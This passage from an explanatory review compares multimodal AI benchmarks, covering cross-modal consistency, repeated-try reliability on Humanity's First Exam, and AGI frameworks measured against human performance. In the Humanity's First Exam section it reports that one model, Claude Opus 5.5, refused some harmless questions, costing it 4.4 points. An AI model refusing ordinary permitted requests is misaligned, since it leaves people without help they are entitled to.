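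The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. GPT-4.1 interprets images well enough that better ones improve its performance on at least some tasks. Many open unified models, however, can't make use of a good image when given one, so improving only their image generation would help little.

A model could also benefit from learning to draw without drawing anything during the test. To look for this, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniG2U-Bench*, compared unified models with the understanding-only models they were built on, or with the closest available substitute. They used 3,000 questions chosen because a picture might help. For each model they separated two changes:

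$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \text{unified, answering directly} - \text{base model}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{draw}} = \text{unified, drawing first} - \text{unified, answering directly}$$

OmniGen2, for example, scored 32.0% when it answered directly, 2.5 points below its base model, and drawing first lowered its score by another 0.1 points. Every model built on a Qwen vision-language model scored 0.2 to 7.8 points lower overall than the Qwen model it was compared with. Bagel scored 2.5 points higher than its comparison model, but that model was a substitute, because Bagel was built from a text-only language model, so its advantage may have nothing to do with drawing.

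Wen and colleagues attribute the losses to interference between the two kinds of training. They rule out simple forgetting because developers also kept training these models on comprehension. That makes forgetting less likely, but a model can still lose some of a skill it is still being trained on, especially if the new data are worse than the old.

Some spatial tasks were exceptions to the trend. When Bagel drew each step, its score rose from 2.1% to 28.1% on mazes and from 0.9% to 19.5% on sliding puzzles. Six of seven models also did better on multi-step spatial questions. But the same procedure reduced Ovis-U1's score from 13.4% to 0.3% on mazes and from 90% to 32% on charts, where redrawing can only lose information.

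Even Bagel's improvement should be interpreted with some caution. Zhu and colleagues point out that step-by-step tests like this, including those in UniG2U-Bench, can reveal how many moves the best solution takes, because they run for that many steps. They attribute most of the benefit of step-by-step drawing in their own tests to this hint. Once they removed the hint, a single well-chosen visual aid was more reliable than drawing each step.

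A generator's finished pictures may also be a poor measure of what it has learned. *What Generation Knows* (2026) describes drawing an intermediate picture as resource-intensive and lossy, and notes that researchers have paid little attention to the generator's internal representations as a source of evidence.

### Generators that solve vision tasks

A generator can also show what it has learned about vision by drawing the answer to a vision task. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's video generator Veo 3 a starting image and a written instruction. To find the edges in a photo, they asked for a video in which the edges turn into black outlines and the objects fade away. Their 18,384 videos cover 62 tasks they judged by eye and seven they measured. They say video models are not explicitly trained on any of the perception tasks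 except removing noise.

Veo 3 scored 0.77 for edge detection, compared with 0.90 for the best specialist. It solved 78% of small mazes when given ten attempts at each, while Veo 2, released months earlier, solved 14%. Allowing ten attempts raises the score somewhat, since a model that solved each maze on one try in seven would also solve about 78% of them within ten independent tries.

A language model rewrites each request before the video generator receives it, so either could have solved a given task. Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved the Sudokus. It is less likely to have solved the mazes, symmetry puzzles and a robot navigation task, because they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably solve these from the image alone.

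Others soon tried the idea in medical imaging. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) mentions a study in which video generators outlined anatomical structures in CT scans.

In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) closed the gap to some specialists by giving Nano Banana Pro a small amount of extra training in drawing its answers in a fixed code. For instance, when the new model, Vision Banana, is asked to mark a skateboard in pure yellow, it produces an image in which a program can pick out the yellow pixels. Vision Banana scored 69.9 on labelling street scenes, ahead of 65.2 for the specialist SAM 3. It was also slightly better than the best specialists at estimating distance, and it still drew about as well as before the extra training.

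These comparisons leave out specialist models trained on the same kind of data as the test, one of which scored 84.2 on the street scenes. Vision Banana's extra training also included the types of task being tested. Gabeur and colleagues argue that so little training could only have taught it the format, so it must already have had the visual knowledge. That is plausible, particularly because none of the extra data came from the benchmarks, but the final scores don't show how much the model learned from the extra training.

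*Video models are in-context learners* (Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues, November 2026) tested two newer video generators by giving them worked examples rather than extra training. In one task, the models had to swap and shift an image's colours according to a stated rule. The task was new, so they couldn't have been trained on it. With only the written rule, Gemini Omni 1.1 did no better than if it had left the image unchanged. A single example reduced its error in 31 of the 32 prompt layouts for still images.

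Examples helped both generators a good deal on three of four standard vision tasks, though neither yet rivals specialists. In the colour task, the same system could carry out a rule it had seen in a picture but not one it had read, so even its ability to draw depended on the form of the request.

These studies are evidence against a simple reading of the Generative AI Paradox, in which generators make pictures without understanding anything about them. A model can hardly outline every object in a new photo without some usable information about where the objects are. But the models gave these answers as pictures, so the results don't show that a generator could use the same information to answer a question in words.

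### How to mark a picture

No answer key can list every acceptable picture, so testers use automatic measures, other models or people to judge generated images. Their choice affects how scores for producing images compare with scores for understanding them.

A program can mark a picture exactly if the format is rigid. For the mazes in Uni-MMMU, it checks the colour of each cell, which is objective, but a model that draws the right maze in the wrong shade of blue may fail. Pictures with a freer format need a looser measure. In MME-Unify's mixed tasks, the program uses CLIP, a model that measures how similar images are, and accepts a picture if it resembles the correct option more than any of the wrong ones. With four diagrams to compare, a meaningless scribble could pass about a quarter of the time. West and colleagues found that the accuracy of OpenCLIP, a relative of CLIP, fell from 100%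 to about 69% when it had to match descriptions to pictures and the alternatives were only subtly wrong. If CLIP has a similar weakness, it would be less able to detect the small differences that a test of understanding depends on.

Model judges can consider more of a picture. Shi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro answer a list of questions about each image, then compared its marks with those of another model and four human experts:

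| Judge | Bagel, direct | Bagel, thinking first | Gain | OneCAT, direct | OneCAT, thinking first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.7 | 47.7 | 15.0 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 35.3 | 59.0 | 23.7 | 35.5 | 44.7 | 9.2 |
| Human experts | 31.5 | 44.2 | 12.7 | 36.0 | 38.8 | 2.8 |

Thinking first helps according to all three judges' scores, but Qwen2.5-VL's scores make the benefit to Bagel look almost twice as large as the experts' scores do. Gemini's scores were close to the experts' throughout. Its largest overestimate was 3.7 points, for Google's own Nano Banana, but it overestimated Bagel by nearly as much in the two-step test, so this doesn't prove a bias towards Google's models.

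In Uni-MMMU, the judge's agreement with people on pictures had a Cohen's kappa of 0.717, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance agreement were 50%, a kappa of 0.717 would mean agreement on about 86% of the pictures. That is good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but judging errors could easily account for a difference of two or three points.

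*UmniBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has a unified model use its own understanding to evaluate the pictures it has drawn. This is convenient because one procedure covers both abilities, but a model that misreads ten past ten as ten past four could draw the first when asked for the second, then mark it correct. UmniBench also lets testers evaluate each ability separately, which is safer.

OmniGenBench, by Wang and colleagues, bases 80% of a picture's score on how well it matches the request, and 10% each on how realistic and how attractive it looks. A realistic, attractive picture of entirely the wrong thing could therefore score 20 out of 100, while a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question scores zero.

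Researchers still use human raters as the standard for checking the other methods, but human raters are slow and expensive, and someone still has to decide what counts as success. Wiedemer and colleagues decided for themselves whether each video had succeeded in the 62 tasks judged by eye. Three outside raters marked the image-editing test, giving one mark for making the requested change and another for making it without altering anything else.

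Tessera's scores of 94 for counting and 80 for drawing don't show that it counts better than it draws. A stricter or more generous judge could change the drawing score by several points without any change in the pictures. A more informative test would be to ask Tessera to draw seven apples, count them by hand, and then ask Tessera how many there are.

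## Whether a model stays consistent across modalities, wordings and repeated tries

Asking Tessera to draw seven apples and then count them tests two abilities on the same content. A tester can also test one ability and change only how the question is presented. If a shared ability explains Tessera's scores, as in the fourth premise, its answers should be about equally good however the question is presented.

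A model is consistent *across modalities* if it does equally well on a problem whether it is presented as text, a picture or a recording. This is most directly relevant to the fourth premise. A large gap in performance between formats suggests that the model learned to handle each one separately.

A model is consistent *across variants* if it still succeeds when someone rewords the question or changes a detail. For example, a model that can count mugs should also be able to count cups. If it can't, its success with the mugs probably depended on something particular to them.

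A model is consistent *across repeats* if it succeeds every time it gets an identical question. Most models generate text partly at random, so their answers can vary from run to run. Repeats reveal little about whether abilities are shared, but testers need them to interpret the other results. If a model gives different answers to 10% of questions when they are repeated, a 10% disagreement between its answers to text and to pictures is no evidence that the modality matters.

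### Equal scores on different questions

Suppose Tessera answers 100 questions as text and the same 100 as pictures, and gets 80 right each time. The two sets of correct answers may be identical, or they may overlap on as few as 60 questions:

| | Right in both | Right only as text | Right only as pictures | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest overlap | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| No connection | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
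| Least overlap | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

An overlap of 66 would be weak evidence of a shared ability, because Tessera would get 64 right in both forms even if its results on the two were unrelated.

A model can score about the same on text and images but still answer individual questions inconsistently. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same questions as text, as an image of that text, and as a mixture of the two. On newly written systems of equations, Mistral-Small scored 60.7% with text and 62.0% with each of the other two forms. Its answers matched across all three forms on only 41.3% of the questions, so it must have answered at least 19% of all the questions correctly as text but incorrectly in another form.

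### Chess, chemistry, music and graphs

Printing a question as an image mostly tests reading. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses four subjects that have separate written and visual notations. A chess position can be a line of letters and numbers or a picture of a board, and a molecule can be a string of symbols or a structural diagram. The other two subjects are music and graphs (networks of points and lines). The benchmark has 3,200 four-option questions.

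GPT-5 scored 80.4% with the written notations and 63.2% with the pictures, and its two answers agreed on 62.7% of the questions. Tang and colleagues compare such figures with the agreement expected by chance. If two unrelated sets of answers are each right with probability $p$, they agree with probability

$$p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{3}$$

The first term covers questions that both get right, and the second covers those on which both happen to choose the same wrong option. The same calculation with GPT-5's two accuracies gives about 53% agreement if there is no connection. Those accuracies allow at most about 83%, and GPT-5's agreement was roughly a third of the way from 53% to 83%.

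Randomness between runs probably explains less than half of the disagreements. GPT-5's answers matched 87.6% of the time when it received the written notation in both runs, once alone and once with the picture.

The gap was 17 points overall, but it also depended heavily on the subject. GPT-5 did slightly better with chess boards than with chess notation, but it scored 80.6% on music in text notation and 34.3% on the same music as sheet music.

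### Adding sound

*Omni models* take in text, images and audio. *XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests them with 10,220 questions, each with a clue and four possible answers. For example, the clue might be the sound of a dog barking and the answers four photographs. Each question has six versions, one for each way of putting the clue in one modality and the answers in another, which makes 61,320 in total.

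Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest-scoring model, averaged 70.6%. It scored 88.6% when matching an image to text, but 58.9% when matching a sound to an image. In one example, it chose the right name for the sound of a didgeridoo but failed to choose the right picture.

XModBench summarises consistency as the standard deviation of a model's six scores, which was 11.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This measure is hard to interpret without the model's average score. PandaGPT's standard deviation was only 0.5 because it was guessing in every version. The standard deviation also compares only total scores, so a model could score the same on two versions while getting different questions right.

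*Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) reports that voice models score 40.4 points lower than text models on average, with the widest gaps on multi-step reasoning. But it compares different models, such as GPT-realtime and GPT-5, so the gap doesn't show how much a single model's score drops when it gets questions as speech instead of text.

### How newer models do

Some models released in early 2026 do almost as well when printed text is shown as an image as when it is typed. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,500 questions, both as typed text and as images. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81.9% on the text and 80.3% on the images, while GPT-5.2 dropped from 69.5% to 57.8%.

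Models have more trouble with photographs and drawings. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced words such as "cards" and "gas tank" with pictures in 1,516 exam questions, using about 4.6 pictures per question. All 42 models scored lower, with drops ranging from 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 points for a small open model. Models trained to reason at length lost 10.1 points on average, while the others lost 25.5.

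Hua and colleagues ruled out longer inputs as the cause, because adding blank white images to the original text changed accuracy by at most one point. They also found that replacing the words with images of the same words produced a much smaller gap, so most of the difficulty lay in recognising what the pictures showed.

The pictures may cause some of that difficulty. Two people who had to choose the intended word from four options were right about 90% of the time. If each picture had a separate 10% chance of misleading a reader, all 4.6 pictures in an average question would be clear only about 62% of the time. The share of questions with an unclear picture is probably much smaller than the remaining 38%, because the rest of the sentence usually helps and Hua and colleagues kept only questions that a model could still answer from captions of the pictures, but a picture rarely conveys exactly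 what the word does.

These benchmarks may not measure the same kind of consistency. Across eight models tested on both SEAM and TokenSwap, accuracy on one benchmark correlated strongly with accuracy on the other, at 0.81 for text and 0.91 for images. The gap between text and image accuracy on one benchmark, however, had a correlation of only −0.03 with the gap on the other. Eight models is a small sample, but it gives no sign that a model with a small gap on one benchmark will also have a small gap on the other.

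### What inconsistency shows about shared representations

A gap in a model's performance between modalities is evidence against the idea that it turns every input into one common representation and reasons from that. But testers first have to check that the model received the input properly.

Image resolution affects some models more than others. When van Sprang and colleagues lowered it from 200 to 50 dots per inch, the share of questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed correctly fell from 94.3% to 57.4%, and its consistency also fell, while InternVL3-14B barely changed. Playback speed can matter too. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) describes a spoken logic question that a model got wrong at normal speed but right when the same recording played 1.2 times faster. Text can also cause problems. Tang and colleagues found that models often split chemical notation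 into meaningless pieces.

Poor reading can't fully explain the inconsistency. When Van Sprang and colleagues counted only questions that a model had transcribed perfectly, consistency still ranged from 6.6% to 90.7%. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that models can recover a problem from an image and solve it from the recovered text, yet do worse when they work directly from the image. According to *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), calculation and formatting errors become more common with images, but conceptual and reasoning errors do not. In these cases, the models seem to have the knowledge but to use it less reliably when the question is an image.

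*Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (Cho and Park, 2026) examines the internal activity of three omni models as they answer XModBench questions from sound and from images. A simple classifier could identify the chosen answer from this activity in both modalities with at least 93.7% accuracy, even when the two answers differed. Shifting the activity for one modality made the answers disagree, while shifting it equally for both mostly preserved agreement.

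The models contradicted themselves even though both modalities led to answers in a common internal format. This inconsistency suggests that sound and images don't reliably produce the same content near the end of the process, although it doesn't rule out a shared representation there.

Consistency can also mislead, because developers can train for it. Hua and colleagues gave one open model extra training on text in which pictures replaced some words. Its gap fell from 23.2 points to 16.7, while the same training without the pictures widened it to 26.8. *Reading, Not Thinking* describes light fine-tuning that raised accuracy on images of text to at least the level of typed text. Such training is useful for scanned documents, but a model that has practised moving between two formats may have learned only that connection, so its consistency is weaker evidence that it could handle a third.

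### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from a Google team, provides newer evidence on variants and repeats. Its questions are meant to be easy for people and to make a model's failure look absurd. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

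The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family contains an original question and three variants that require the same skill but change names, order or layout, and may also change the answer. Images accompany 58% of the questions.

Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times on each of 18 models. If a model gets $c$ of the six right, the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all correct is

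$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

Each question's result is 1 for six correct tries, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four, and zero for fewer. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance of 16 correct answers in a row, four for each question. The exam's main score is the average of this chance over all families.

The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on the stricter score, with scores ranging from 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on the stricter score. Its refusals to answer some harmless questions account for 4.4 of those points.

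Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Another AI model assigned these causes, and a second model's labels matched in 84% of the cases it checked. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its stricter score on vision only from 66.8% to 69.9%, compared with a rise from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and step-by-step procedures.

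### How the choice of questions shapes the result

The 85.8% doesn't estimate how reliably these models answer easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models failed it at least once in four tries. They applied a similar rule to the variants.

Random errors could easily meet the requirement of one error in 20 attempts. If the five models had erred at random on 3% of attempts, about 46% of ordinary questions would have qualified for the exam. The exam therefore probably mixes questions that are hard for models with others that one model got wrong by chance.

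Sixteen of the 18 tested models came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so the team couldn't have written questions to catch those models' mistakes, though the newer models may share weaknesses with their predecessors. The team later used some tested models' answers to check the questions for flaws and to choose which variant to drop from each family. The seven models used to choose the variants were three from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, which may have given OpenAI's newer models a small advantage.

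### Random slips and fixed gaps

Two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. One might have a small chance of failing any question, while the other might always fail a few questions and never fail the rest. Suppose a model with single-try accuracy $p$ makes 16 attempts across a family of four different questions. If every attempt has the same independent chance of failing, the chance that all 16 answers are correct is $p^{16}$. If the model instead gets each question either always right or always wrong, and failures on different questions are independent, the chance is $p^4$, because repeating a question doesn't change the result.

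| Model | One try | 16 in a row, random slips | 16 in a row, fixed gaps | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 91% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 84% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 69% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 22% | 18.6% |

All four results are much closer to fixed gaps, though not every failure is permanent. Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the average shortfall to questions that a model failed all six times, and half to questions that it got right only sometimes. The calculation shows that these occasional failures also cluster on particular questions.

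The mix of consistent and occasional failures differs between models. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 97.9% of the questions at least once in four tries and 97.5% on all four, so almost all its failures were on questions it missed every time. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 83.6% and 52.6%. Taking the most common answer from several runs should noticeably improve Flash-Lite's score but would barely change GPT-6.2 Astra's.

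Six tries leave some doubt about how reliably a model can answer any one question. A model with a 20% chance of answering a question correctly would still fail all six tries about 26% of the time, and one with a 90% chance would pass all six only 53% of the time.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, because they solved at least one question in nearly every family. That standard is very lenient, since someone guessing at yes-or-no questions would almost always get at least one right in 16 tries.

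The better evidence is how failures are distributed within each family of four related questions. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one question, and the model got the other three right every time. Different models often failed the same question. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. A model that couldn't reason about space at all should have failed the other three variants too.

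This evidence gives the fourth premise mixed support. The models' skills carry over to most variants, but some small changes to a picture can make them fail repeatedly. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* reports a similar pattern in VisFactor. On some of its tasks, people either succeed almost every time or do no better than chance, while models often score in between.

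On other tests, models fail whole questions, not just single variants. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models each had three tries at 2,876 visual questions, and 16% of the questions went unsolved in all 24 tries. Among counting questions, the share was 62%. If each try had an independent 10% chance of success, all 24 would fail only 8% of the time. On the 85 visual questions of *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), people averaged 96.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 10.6%. These results predate the newest models, but they give reason to doubt that models can already do every easy visual task and only need to become more reliable.

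### How consistent people are

People also make careless mistakes. Four people tried each original question in Humanity's First Exam without calculators or other tools, and 90.8% of their answers were right. That is lower than the top five models' accuracy on a single try, even though Kelly and colleagues had removed questions that fewer than three of the four people solved. One of the removed questions asked for a list of the capital letters in a sentence, and three of the four people left a letter out or added one.

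These people did not answer the variants or repeat any question. If their mistakes were random, a person with 90.8% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time, far less often than the best models. The exam therefore doesn't show that people are more consistent than leading models on these questions. People were least accurate on mathematics and procedures and most accurate on vision, and the reverse was true for the models.

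So an occasional slip is poor evidence against general ability, in a person or a model. A large, systematic gap between formats is better evidence, and XModBench compares people with models on this. People averaged 91.5%, and their scores on the six modality pairings ranged from 86.4% to 95.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranged from 58.9% to 88.6%. People also found some pairings harder than others, but their scores varied by only about 9 points, compared with about 30 for the model. Newer omni models may have narrowed that difference.

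## Frameworks that measure AI against human cognition

Even if Tessera passed every check so far, its average of 88 wouldn't show how close its abilities are to a human's. The 88 is a share of the marks on five tests, and nobody knows what mark a person would need to count as generally intelligent. The fifth premise needs a scale based on human performance, and building one means choosing which people to use and which abilities to test. General-Level avoids these choices because even its Level 5 compares models only with specialist systems. Other frameworks do compare models with people, but they differ in which people and abilities they include.

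### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented *Levels of AGI* in 2023. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later paper from the same company, explain that the earlier framework treats intelligence as a continuum with many dimensions and looks for systems that are both highly capable and highly general. Morris and colleagues rate the two separately. A system is either narrow or general, and its performance falls into one of six levels:

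| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0, No AI | No AI involved |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human |

AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, was classed as a Superhuman narrow system, and ChatGPT as a general system at only the Emerging level. Competent AGI, the level closest to the everyday idea of human-level AI, requires a system to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

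Comparing a system with skilled adults sets a stricter standard than comparing it with all adults. On a test of English writing, for example, Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who are fluent and literate in English. Tessera's drawings might beat those of 95% of all adults but only 30% of people who draw regularly, so its level for drawing depends on which group the tester picks.

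"Most" leaves even more room for disagreement, because the framework has no fixed list of tasks. A model that passes college exams but misreads street scenes could be rated Competent if the list is mostly exams but fall short if it is mostly street scenes. Human percentiles make each score easier to interpret, but they don't solve the problem of choosing a fair sample of tasks, which the second premise raises.

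### An AGI score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its skill at them. It scores AI on a fixed list of ten broad abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of factor analysis of human test results. The theory places a general factor above a set of broad abilities, each of which covers many narrow ones. The paper gives each of its ten abilities 10 points and divides those points among narrower skills.

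| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's four points for vision came from perception, where it scored two out of four, and generating images and video, where it scored two out of three. It scored zero on visual reasoning, which includes mentally rotating shapes, and on scanning a picture, such as finding the way through a maze. In hearing, it got full marks for transcribing speech and two out of three for its own voice, but zero for rhythm, musical judgement and telling similar speech sounds apart.

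Images and sound account for 12 of the 30 points that separate the two models. Ten of those points come from vision and hearing, and two come from working memory for pictures and mixed input. Some of that gain depends on which version of GPT-4 the comparison uses. Hendrycks and colleagues treat GPT-4 as unable to perceive images, but GPT-4V, which could, also came out in 2023.

The AGI score has no official dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, and anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available. This keeps the framework current when models master a particular benchmark, but two graders could give the same model different scores. The two published profiles date from October 2025, and the models they describe have since had several successors.

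A total score can hide a complete failure. A model with full marks for everything except storing new memories would score 90%, although it would forget each conversation as soon as it ended. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and recommend publishing the score for each ability. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. If that is right, the harmonic mean or the lowest score would be a better overall measure than a sum. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero on either measure, which would hide all the progress between them.

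A model's strength in one area can also hide a weakness in another, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". For instance, developers give a model very long inputs so that it can reread last week's notes, which it would otherwise have forgotten. This works for a while, but it takes a lot of computation, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it fails on tasks that build up weeks of context.

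The score also lacks a human baseline. A score of 100% represents mastery of everything on the list, including calculus, world history and musical rhythm, which Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge is more than a college degree implies. Many well-educated adults would probably score lower, but nobody can tell whether they would typically score 95% or 75% without testing some.

### Profiles against a sample of people

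To fill that gap, Burnell and colleagues propose a framework of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Mathematics has no category of its own, and speed is measured separately because it depends partly on hardware.

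Perception includes much of what multimodal benchmarks test, such as counting objects, judging distance, recognising sounds and combining the senses. Burnell and colleagues list text as a separate kind of perception, because models receive it as tokens while people have to see or touch it. They consider receiving tokens an easier version of reading, and think an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person reading it on a page. They also think a system may not need every human sense to behave intelligently.

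The protocol has three stages. First, testers give the system many private tasks that independent auditors have checked. These tasks test each faculty in several formats and include some that people find easy. Next, a large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the testers calculate what share of those people the system beats on each faculty, and how uncertain that figure is.

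According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the human median on any of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. One that is above the median on all ten should do well in many settings. Most people would not meet that second standard. If people's scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would beat the median on every one. If each pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, the share would be one in eleven. The profile therefore compares a system with the abilities of people as a group.

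The paper profiles only invented systems. Good private tests don't yet exist for much of the framework, so *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google planned to announce the results on 1 June 2026, but no profile of a real model seems to have followed.

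### Equal weights and one-off tests

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) criticizes the AGI score for weighting abilities equally and testing them only once. Equal weights treat a total inability to store memories as no worse than a total lack of speed, although a slow system can still learn. A single round of testing can't show whether an ability lasts.

Both objections come from Reynolds's view that intelligence is what philosophers of science call a *homeostatic property cluster*, a set of properties that tend to occur together because something keeps them together. Members of a species, for example, share many traits because they share ancestors and breed with one another. In the case of intelligence, someone whose working memory suffers under stress can compensate by concentrating harder or relying on what they already know. On this view, a system with the right abilities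 but no mechanisms keeping them together would have a good profile without being generally intelligent.

Reynolds would therefore give more weight to abilities that matter more to the rest of the cluster:

$$w_i = \lambda\, g_i + \mu\, s_i, \qquad \lambda + \mu = 1$$

Here $g_i$ reflects how strongly ability $i$ goes with the general factor in people, and $s_i$ is a judgement about how many other abilities depend on it. Reynolds sets $\lambda$ between 0.6 and 0.9, so the human data count for more. The example weights range from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed, with 8% each for vision and hearing and 7% each for storing and retrieving memories. Applying them to the published profiles gives these totals:

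| Model | Equal weights | Reynolds's example weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 29.8 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 63.9 |
| Perfect except for storing memories | 90 | 93 |

The new weights make the amnesia problem slightly worse, because a model that can't store memories now loses 7 points instead of 10. The use of human data may partly explain this. Factor analysis detects only differences, and nearly everyone can store memories, so that ability does little to distinguish one person from another. It might matter far more in a comparison between people and machines. Reynolds offers the weights as a starting point and would revise them once researchers can weaken one ability in an AI system and measure the effect on the others.

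To test whether abilities last, Reynolds proposes three measures. One checks whether a model still knows what it learned in an earlier session, and another whether it corrects its own mistakes over repeated attempts. The third compares a model's profile before and after a change in the testing conditions, such as a delay or the removal of a tool. It takes the average correlation $\bar r$ between the profiles and converts it to a scale from 0 to 1:

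$$\text{profile stability} = \frac{1 + \bar r}{2}$$

A correlation ignores the overall level of the scores. If removing a search tool halved all ten of a model's scores, the profile would keep its shape and the model would get a perfect 1 for stability. A randomly rearranged profile would get about 0.5. The measure is useful only when read alongside the scores.

A delay also affects a model differently than a person. Reynolds imagines a model that scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow. A person might get worse overnight, but a finished model's parameters don't change between sessions, so it should do equally well on both days, apart from random variation. It does lose anything it picked up during the first session. The test of earlier learning is therefore the strongest of the three, and it measures the ability on which GPT-5 scored zero.

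### What a human test means for a machine

Psychologists test how much a person can hold in mind by reading out a list of digits and asking for them in reverse order. A language model has the list in its input and can refer back to every digit as it answers. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for this kind of memory, which shows that they can do the task but not that they have anything like human working memory.

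Burnell and colleagues set this worry aside because their framework concerns what a system can do, not how it does it. That is reasonable if the claim is only that a model can do the task tested, such as reversing a list. It is less reasonable when a short test is used to measure a broad ability, because psychologists established the link between the two by testing people. Raven's matrices are among the best measures of human reasoning, yet models' scores on an image version barely correlated with their averages on other benchmarks.

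Human tests also have a ceiling. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics, so no later mathematical discovery can raise its total. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem, but scored 7.8% on a set of simple puzzle games. People would find the games much easier than the conjecture, so a scale based on human difficulty would place the model above people on the conjecture and below them on the games.

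Hendrycks and colleagues measure AI against humans because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They don't intend the score to predict how much work AI will take over, or to reward a model for knowing more than any one person could. Burnell and colleagues also start from human cognition, but they expect some human faculties to be irrelevant to machines, and note that AI systems already have abilities people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. A system that can't keep a beat might therefore fall short of AGI on a human scale even if it can do work that no human can.

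### ARC-AGI and the ability to learn

The ARC-AGI tests, designed by the researcher François Chollet, measure how quickly a system works out unfamiliar puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, chose unfamiliar puzzles because a model can do well on an exam when its training covered the subject. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

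This ability counts for little in the AGI score. Hendrycks and colleagues include ARC puzzles under reasoning, where GPT-5 already had seven of ten possible points. Earning the other three would have raised its total from 57 to 60.

The first two versions of ARC-AGI consist of still grids of coloured squares. In ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, a system plays simple two-dimensional games without instructions. It has to explore, infer the rules and the goal, and plan its moves. About 500 members of the public played the games first, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. A model's score depends on how its number of actions compares with that baseline.

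ARC Prize states that humans can solve all the games. This must mean humans collectively, because OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average tester would have scored 48%. A model that scores 60% can therefore do better than most people but worse than people do collectively.

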